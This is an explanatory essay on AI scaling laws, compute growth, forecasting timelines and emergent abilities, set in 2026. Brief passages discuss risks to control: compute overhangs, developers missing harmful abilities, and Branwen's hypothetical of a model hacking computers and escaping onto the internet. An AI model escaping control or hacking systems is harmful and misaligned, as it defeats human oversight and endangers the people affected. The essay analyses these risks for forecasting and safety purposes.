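Nostalgebraist was therefore wrong about abstract reasoning, which is now among the models' strongest abilities. The prediction about senseless failures has proved more accurate.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four that differ slightly in wording or detail. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also measured how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% of families, while Claude Fable 5.2, a public model from the company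 behind the Riemann proof, scored 73.7%.

The errors resemble a pattern that nostalgebraist had described using a mathematics test. A student who gets half the answers wrong has usually failed to learn half the material, but a language model may be able to solve all the problems and still fail half of them, at random or because of the wording. In the 2026 test, when one of the twelve best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one question was only a weak sign that it would fail the others. But the failures were not pure chance, because different models tended to fail the same question in a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

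The test is limited evidence about text prediction for several reasons. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores do not show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. People answered the first question of each family correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody measured whether they could answer sixteen times without a mistake. Also, 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and text prediction was never likely to teach a model visual skills such as counting overlapping keys in a photograph. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported a much larger gap on a set of visual puzzles. The best of six models solved 10.6% of them and people solved 96.1%, though newer models have since replaced all six.

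In about 8% of its wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of accounting for the detail the researchers had changed. This kind of error does look like the work of a text predictor, because a model that relies on what usually comes next will give the familiar answer to a familiar riddle.

The two records are compatible because mathematical research tolerates failed attempts better than unsupervised routine work does. A mathematician needs a proof only once and can discard the failures. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and full solutions to roughly 6% of them still amounted to more than 200 solved problems. When a model does routine work without supervision, its user has to live with every mistake. The same system can therefore have very high ability and uneven reliability, which we wouldn't expect from either the enthusiasts'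 view that understanding steadily deepens or the sceptics' view that the models produce hollow imitation.

### Why pretraining cannot take all the credit

GPT-3 had only pretraining, so all its abilities came from learning to predict text. The models of 2026 are also trained with reinforcement learning, many take in images, and they usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

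Reasoning while answering can improve a model's results a great deal. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, with its reasoning switched off, and it got all sixteen answers right for only 8.0% of families. With reasoning set to high, it did so for 44.7%. For the larger Gemini 4 Carbon, lowering the reasoning effort from high to low cut the score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on visual questions only from 69.9% to 66.8%. These comparisons show what reasoning adds while a model is answering, but not how much of its skill at reasoning came from text and how much from later training.

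Later training may have improved models since GPT-3 mostly by bringing out abilities that pretraining had already created, or it may have created new ones. Nostalgebraist leaned towards the first explanation in 2021, because researchers could get the full benefit of fine-tuning by adjusting only a small set of parameters, which in effect makes existing patterns stronger or weaker. If reinforcement learning works the same way, the rewards brought out abilities the model already had, and the proofs support the pretraining thesis. But the 2021 evidence came from fine-tuning, and rewarding a model for correct mathematics over a long period could teach it methods that appear in no text.

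Researchers cannot tell which of these readings is right from the scores of finished models. They would have to compare the same model before and after the later training, and give the earlier version enough attempts and good enough prompts to show what it could do. Until then, the proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis than for the idea that predicting text is enough by itself, because the strong scaling hypothesis always allowed for simple reinforcement learning on top of a large network.

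## How much further scale could go, and how far it went

Even if lower loss brings general ability, very capable systems will come soon only if someone pays for much larger training runs. In 2020, the main reason to expect someone to do so was that GPT-3 had cost so little.

### The overhang

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. In a July 2020 blog post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones estimated that this compute cost about $5 million and guessed that salaries had added another $10 million. The compute estimate assumes chips that cost $10,000 each and last a year, or roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day.

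An overhang is a stock of affordable but unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in scale. Jones thought one already existed. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from market. Cheaper chips might also cut the price of compute by more than a factor of ten. Altogether, Jones judged that companies could afford to increase compute by a further 100 to 1,000 times, and expected the first 100-fold projects within months.

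Branwen made the same case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, estimating that a model 100 times as large would cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. The obstacle was "less hardware than human", because the laboratories with enough money did not believe in scaling.

An overhang makes control harder because a sudden jump in scale leaves researchers no models of intermediate size to study first. Branwen also pointed to a second kind of overhang, which arises because training a model takes far more compute than running it. A laboratory that has just trained a model can therefore run thousands of copies on the same machines.

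### What the curve could and could not predict

The table extends the curve fitted to GPT-3 and smaller versions of it to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. It compares this forecast with the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, assuming compute is split in the best way between model size and the amount of training text. Losses are in nats.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Cost at GPT-3's price | Loss on OpenAI's curve | Loss from DeepMind's corrected formula | Text needed under that formula |
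|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | 1.73 | 1.99 | 1 trillion tokens |
| 10 | $50 million | 1.55 | 1.94 | 3 trillion |
| 100 | $500 million | 1.39 | 1.90 | 10 trillion |
| 1,000 | $5 billion | 1.24 | 1.87 | 32 trillion |

The two columns give losses on different text, so only the changes within each column can be compared. Over a thousandfold increase, OpenAI's curve falls by 0.49 nats and DeepMind's formula by only 0.12. OpenAI's curve falls further because it has no floor, whereas DeepMind's formula levels off at 1.82 nats. In 2020, nobody could tell from OpenAI's curve alone how close GPT-3 was to such a floor.

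Even with an exact forecast of the loss, no one could have known what the model would be able to do, just as no one could have predicted from GPT-3's loss that it would learn three-digit addition but not how to reverse words. Branwen noted that, as of December 2020, almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

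Branwen also tried to work out when someone would train a model with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, the essay's estimate of what it would take to match people at predicting text. If the compute used in the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported in 2018, this would happen in 2027. If developers instead waited for the model to become cheaper, with costs halving every 16 months, the price would fall from $10 trillion to about $1 billion by 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible. The compute estimate was also wrong, since GPT-3 already predicted text better than people do.

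### Cotra's timeline

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to use compute to forecast when advanced AI could arrive. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra started with the human brain. She estimated that a model able to do what a brain does would need about 10^16 operations per second to run. At roughly ten operations per parameter, that implies 10^15 parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3. She then used scaling trends from earlier machine-learning projects to estimate how much training such a model would need:

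training compute ≈ H × 10^30 operations.

H is the "horizon", the number of seconds a model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A text predictor gets feedback almost at once, but someone planning a research project may wait months. Training would take about three million times GPT-3's compute with a horizon of one second, and a million times more than that with a horizon of a million seconds, or about twelve days.

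Cotra also gave some weight to other starting points, from the computation in one human lifetime to that in the whole of evolution. Finally, she compared these requirements with what developers could buy each year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and growing budgets. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

Cotra's report stated its assumptions, so readers could change one and see the effect on the date. But scaling laws could not determine the most important ones. Nobody had measured what horizon a useful system needs, or whether a model has to match the brain's computation to match its abilities. In 2022 she moved her median date earlier, to 2040.

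### The race that Branwen doubted

For more than two years, the overhang stayed mostly unused. Branwen had thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would "kick off an 'arms race'". In October 2020, five months after the paper, no other laboratory had published a comparable model with a tenth as many parameters. Nine months after the post on the overhang, Jones admitted that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". The money existed, but persuading the people who controlled it to spend it had been much harder than Jones expected.

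The change came when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written earlier that year, Branwen had predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a note added in 2025, he called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT became the "Sputnik moment" that no one had foreseen, even inside OpenAI, and the big companies rushed to compete. In another 2025 note, Branwen answered "Roughly, yes" to the old question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

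Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Jones was right about how much more scale was affordable but wrong about the speed, since it took five years instead of months. At the same rate of growth, the largest run would reach 10^30 operations, Cotra's figure for a one-second horizon, in about 2030.

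Spending on the largest training runs has grown more slowly than their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, it rose 2.4-fold a year, to hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025. The rest of the growth in compute came from getting more operations per dollar.

Total spending is far larger, because companies also pay for experiments, failed runs and running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and another $2.7 billion on running models for customers. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost the company almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. As of June, the largest cloud companies were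 on course to spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Much of this money goes into enormous data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists these as the three largest in November:

| Data center | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts |
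| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Estimates like this are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Epoch AI also measures sites by computing power, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 chips in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40% of that, a site of the larger size could repeat GPT-3's training in about 17 minutes. A run 1,000 times as large would take 12 days.

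### Text

In 2020, Jones calculated that a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, and did not expect this to be a serious obstacle. The world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words. But Jones started from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and assumed that text should grow with the square root of compute. This estimate was too low because GPT-3 had trained on too little text for its size. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same run would need 32 trillion tokens. Many books are also under copyright or exist only on paper.

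Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens. A training run that followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would use all of it once at roughly 90,000 times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run will reach that point around the start of 2028. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, will use up the stock with less compute.

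Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, said at a conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will end" because "we have but one internet."

Developers can put off that point by repeating good text, adding images and video, or filtering text better so that models learn more from each token. They can also have models write new material, which is most useful where a program can check it, as with code and mathematics. None of these fully replaces new human text, and models learn less each time text is repeated. But the shortage had not stopped progress by February 2026, when Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still bringing gains at Anthropic.

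### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the world's AI computing uses tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to New York State. The largest site Epoch expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2,263 megawatts for its computing equipment, only a little more than twice today's record. That looks like a severe limit on training runs that grow fivefold a year.

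The power constraint is less severe than it looks, because newer chips do more work with the same power and a developer can spread one run over several sites. Developers have also trained models for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But they cannot keep lengthening runs forever, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Epoch thinks growth in training compute could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers use more chips instead.

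The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of new chips will double every year. That cannot last for long, though there is still some room for it, since the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute and each uses only part of its compute on any one run.

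Money could also run short. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion before it opens, and in June 2026 Epoch expected the largest cloud companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations later that year. Another Epoch study, of Anthropic, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That could change if investors lose confidence. In 2022, Branwen listed an economic downturn and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, among the main threats to scaling. An invasion could set chip production back by years. Branwen considered a downturn less serious, because hardware would keep improving, leaving a new overhang for developers to use later.

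### Diminishing returns

Under a power law, each further 10% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last. Critics see this as a reason to expect progress to stall. The usual answer is that compute has grown exponentially, so progress is steady from year to year despite the diminishing returns.

On OpenAI's curve, fivefold annual growth in compute lowers the loss by about 7% a year. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold, the rate of new chip supply, the loss would fall by about 4% a year, a little over half as fast, even if the scaling law held perfectly. A forecast of rapid progress from pretraining therefore depends on both the scaling law and how long companies can keep multiplying their budgets.

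By DeepMind's corrected formula, even a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, divided optimally between model size and training data, would lower the loss only from GPT-3's 2.01 nats to 1.87. Models have improved far more than one would expect from such a small drop, partly because small differences in loss can reflect important skills, and partly because developers found other ways to use compute.

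### Scaling reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model makes many attempts at each problem. A program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the compute goes into producing attempts, so a developer can use more of it without collecting more human text, as long as there are enough problems.

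In the February 2026 interview, Patel said there was no publicly known scaling law for this kind of training. Amodei replied that developers were seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". Some companies had published results on mathematics contests in which the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Amodei said Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks.

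Public evidence was scarce but did exist. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare training methods. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising with the logarithm of compute forever. They therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B).

Here R0 is the score before training, A is the ceiling the method approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Near the middle, the curve looks like the straight line Amodei described.

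Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted its results at 100,000 hours of chip time. So reinforcement learning can be predictable too, at least with a stable method and on problems like those used in training. But the choice of method mattered more than it does in pretraining. Some methods had a lower ceiling than others, which more compute would not have raised, so a developer who scales up the wrong one can waste most of the money spent on it.

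The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that scaling up reinforcement learning brought poor returns. From graphs that OpenAI had published, he estimated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved scores about as much as letting the model run for three times as long when answering. The first increases were cheap because reinforcement learning initially cost very little compared with pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total cost of training 5.5 times as large.

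### Thinking time

A model can also use more compute after training, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Its parameters stay the same, but it can check its steps and try another approach when one fails. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, trains the model to use a longer chain well.

Training costs the same whether a model answers one question or a billion, but users must pay for a longer chain of reasoning every time they want one. Ord saw this as a continuing burden, because harder problems will need more reasoning. It also means a developer can reach a new level of ability before most people can afford to use it. However, the hardware for running models this way is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity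 grew 2.6-fold.

### Whether the new kind of scaling generalizes

Sutskever doubted further scaling for a more basic reason than cost. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalized far worse than people.

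Sutton had raised a similar objection, that true human-like learning would not need specially built exercises. Patel put this to Amodei, who answered that the exercises were not meant to cover every skill. He thought reinforcement learning was broadening from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and that it would generalize as pretraining had when it broadened between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Amodei conceded that models need trillions of words while people need far fewer, and called this a real puzzle. He tentatively suggested that, because a model starts from random numbers, training does some of what evolution did for the human brain.

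Amodei was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He expected models to do the whole job of programming within one or two years, because a computer can run the code and test the result. His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said that skills from tasks that can be checked were already carrying over to those that can't.

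The evidence since then partly supports both sides. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it hard to argue that scaling had run its course by 2025, but mathematics is unusually easy to check. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That is one organisation's judgement of its own kind of work, and it does not show whether more scale would close the gap.

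### Better methods and cheaper answers

Larger budgets explain how developers reach new scores, but not why it becomes cheaper to match old ones. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

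That example is a 750-fold fall, much faster than the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the score. Its own estimate was fivefold to tenfold.

The price of reaching a given score has fallen much faster than the price of computing, so most of the fall must come from something other than scale or cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* tried to isolate the other causes by looking only at models that anyone can download, where competition keeps profits low, and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better methods.

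A threefold gain from methods is substantial beside a fivefold annual increase in training compute, though the two are not strictly comparable, since the first concerns the cost of running models and the second the size of training runs. They are also hard to separate. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one, so the small model's efficiency depends partly on the compute already used on the large one. Developers also use a great deal of compute to find better methods.

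This counts against the strictest reading of Amodei's Big Blob memo, in which clever techniques hardly matter, but it is compatible with the strong scaling hypothesis, which allows for steady improvement in existing methods. It also means that a limit on training runs would delay new abilities more than it would slow the spread of existing ones. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost about $1 in less than three years.

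## Smooth loss and unforeseen abilities

A developer could forecast a model's loss before paying for a very expensive training run, but not what the model would be able to do. Nobody can prepare for an ability they do not expect, so this unpredictability was the first reason to worry about control.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the problem in their 2020 paper on scaling laws. They compared falling loss to economic growth. An economy can grow smoothly for decades, but the growth figures don't show which inventions produced that growth.

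### Averages and single tasks

Two years later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan, Brown, Amodei and Clark, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. The two are compatible because the loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

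The paper's three examples of sudden gains were in three-digit addition, the MMLU set of exam questions, and programming. The addition example came from GPT-3. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. In programming, Google's models had barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, and then the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. The programming result is better evidence of suddenness than the Gopher result, because the Gopher models compared differ nearly fiftyfold in size.

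Ganguli and colleagues also described how a model's abilities can surprise its developers even without a sudden gain in performance. A language model accepts any text as input, so its developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss anything with the right inputs.

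To show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, the researchers asked Anthropic's own language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. They thought nobody should use a language model for this. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a program designed for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Accuracy had risen gradually with model size, so a developer could have predicted this ability, but only if they had thought to test for it.

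### From surprise to risk

Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws make a large investment less financially risky, because a company can use them to predict that a larger model will be better in general. The company therefore builds the model without knowing everything it will be able to do, and some of the unknown abilities may be harmful. Experiments on small models are of limited help, because many of the most surprising abilities appear only in large ones. The researchers concluded that developers were likely to discover safety problems after they had built and released a model.

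The last step in the argument is the weakest, because a developer can test a finished model before releasing it. An ability that appeared unexpectedly in training would surprise the public only if the tests missed it. But tests cover only what somebody thought to look for, and in 2022 there were no agreed standards for what to test. The paper also acknowledged that its examples of sudden gains were harmless. The examples showed that abilities could appear unexpectedly, and the paper inferred that dangerous ones could too.

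### The dispute over GPT-3's trend line

The same gap divided people forecasting whether powerful AI would arrive suddenly or gradually. In a debate published in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expected an abrupt change. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected weaker versions of each important ability to come first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explained that gradual progress would give people time to test how systems slightly below human level behaved.

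Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, supported him with a graph of perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old benchmark for language models. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend.

Branwen replied to Barnett that the graph measured the wrong thing. Nobody could have predicted from perplexity scores that a model would be useful at one score but a toy at a slightly worse one. Branwen imagined asking a forecaster how low the loss must go before a model could hack into computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster could offer to extend the line, but would have no idea where on it that ability would appear. Branwen suspected that the line was smooth only because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which rose suddenly.

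Yudkowsky took Branwen's side. Christiano answered that he was not relying on perplexity, and would forecast gradual change in revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. Branwen had the stronger argument about GPT-3 itself. Barnett could not name anyone when asked who had predicted in 2018 that learning from examples in the prompt would appear at about GPT-3's size. But this showed only that people had failed to predict the ability, not that it had appeared suddenly.

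Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually made different forecasts about one specific ability. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. The forecasting site Metaculus also gave about 8% to a stricter version, with a median date of 2039. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. This result hardly settles the debate, because it favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of only about two. But it does show that informed people forecasting one well-defined ability four years ahead all thought the actual outcome unlikely.

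### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the curve.

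The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities first appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
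| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that a model's failure can be misleading. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed at WiC partly because it read in only one direction. PaLM also read in only one direction, but it did better than chance once it was large enough.

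These thresholds are not fixed. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, even though GPT-3 and a LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, had not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might be one reason. At first, fine-tuning to follow written instructions seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A developer therefore cannot rule out an ability just by keeping a model below a certain size.

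Testing a model at release also does not show everything it can do. The list includes techniques for getting GPT-3 to reason step by step that researchers published in 2022, two years after the model came out, so OpenAI could not have tested their effects before releasing it.

### The choice of measure

Wei and colleagues had noted that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models that still scored close to chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made this the main explanation. They argued that a model's performance on each token improves smoothly, and that the apparent jump comes from how researchers score the answers.

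If a model's loss on a token is L nats, it gives the right token a probability of

p = e^(−L).

Suppose a task requires n tokens in a row, the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, and errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of success is then about

accuracy ≈ p^n.

For a sum with a five-digit answer and one token per digit, accuracy on the whole answer is p^5, where p is the accuracy per digit. If accuracy per digit rises from 0.3 to 0.6, accuracy on the whole answer rises only from 0.2% to 8%, which looks almost flat on a graph. If accuracy per digit rises by the same amount again, to 0.9, accuracy on the whole answer rises from 8% to 59%, so the score jumps even though the model has improved steadily.

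Small tests make the jump in ability look sharper. A model that gets one sum in 10,000 right will probably score zero on a test of 2,000 sums, which makes it look as if it can't do them at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One accepted only an exact match, and the other gave full credit if the model rated the right option highest and none otherwise. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where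 nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

There is strong evidence that scoring exaggerates jumps, but weaker evidence that it creates all of them. The arithmetic tests used the only four model sizes OpenAI offered, none of them between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the smooth curve has no points in the range where addition had improved most. The formula also doesn't remove the jump in GPT-3's published scores on three-digit addition. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, accuracy per digit rose only from about 13% to 21% between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, then to 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion.

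### What users and attackers need

Schaeffer suggested in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that, given the result, people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

Others disagreed in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Wei replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The same is true of many dangerous tasks. An attacker gains little from a program for breaking into a computer network if one of its steps fails, so the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm. A model that gets modestly better at each step can therefore go from harmless to dangerous.

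But the smoother measure may still give developers some warning. If a developer knows that its models get 60% of a task's steps right, and that this figure is rising steadily, it can estimate when the models will complete the whole task. Schaeffer's result is therefore more reassuring for forecasters than for users, and it helps forecasters only if they have chosen the task and the measure in advance. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which measures would show a jump, or when.

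Later experiments found jumps in performance that a smoother measure did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared task performance with pretraining loss instead of model size. On MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exams, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and then they improved. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Developers can forecast loss, so a known threshold helps them predict when later models will gain an ability, but they can find the threshold only after some model has gained it.

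Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying their size and random starting values. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, depending on whether they had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. The probability of landing in the successful group rose gradually with size. But someone who trained only one model of each size could easily see failure at one size and success at the next.

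Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced the strict score with a continuous one based on loss. They also took 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, reset part of each copy at random, and trained the copies further on news and exam questions. These copies again split into two groups. Some never learned to answer in multiple-choice form, while all copies of a model three times as large did.

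These models were tiny by current standards, and resetting part of a model is only a substitute for training it from scratch. But if large models behave the same way, even a perfect theory of scale would give only the probability that a model will have a certain ability. A developer that can afford only one very large run would not know beforehand whether its model would have that ability. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the 2026 survey, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

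### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Developers can now forecast some test scores, especially when they know the test in advance and smaller models already have some success at it. Along with GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute. The prediction was accurate for most of the problems. But OpenAI's technical report described a test of whether models judge past decisions fairly, on which earlier models had become worse as they grew. GPT-4 did very well on it, although extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score than its predecessors'.

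Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 passes if the strongest wrong option has 0.3 but fails if that option has 0.5. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option, which can't be determined from the loss on the right answer.

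Fine-tuning can give earlier warning of a new ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on a task they could not yet do from a prompt. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a smaller scale than ordinary ones did, and training on more examples lowered that scale further. The researchers used this pattern to predict, in some cases, when an ability would appear in models with up to four times as much compute. This warning is useful, but it comes less than a year ahead when compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold annually.

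### Broad trends and their blind spots

Other forecasts track a broad measure over time rather than single tests. The evaluation group METR (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long a task could be before a model's success rate fell to 50%. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows tenfold in just under two years.

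Task length means more to most people than loss does because it relates to how much work a model can do without help. But it is an average over many tasks, so two models with the same score can succeed at different ones. A 50% success rate is also far too low for much practical work, and the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model.

Google DeepMind combines many results in an internal capability index. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed an above-trend score for one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. This is evidence against a sudden acceleration there, but it does not rule out startling individual results. The following month, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal models, and no one could have predicted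 the date of that proof from an index of general capability.

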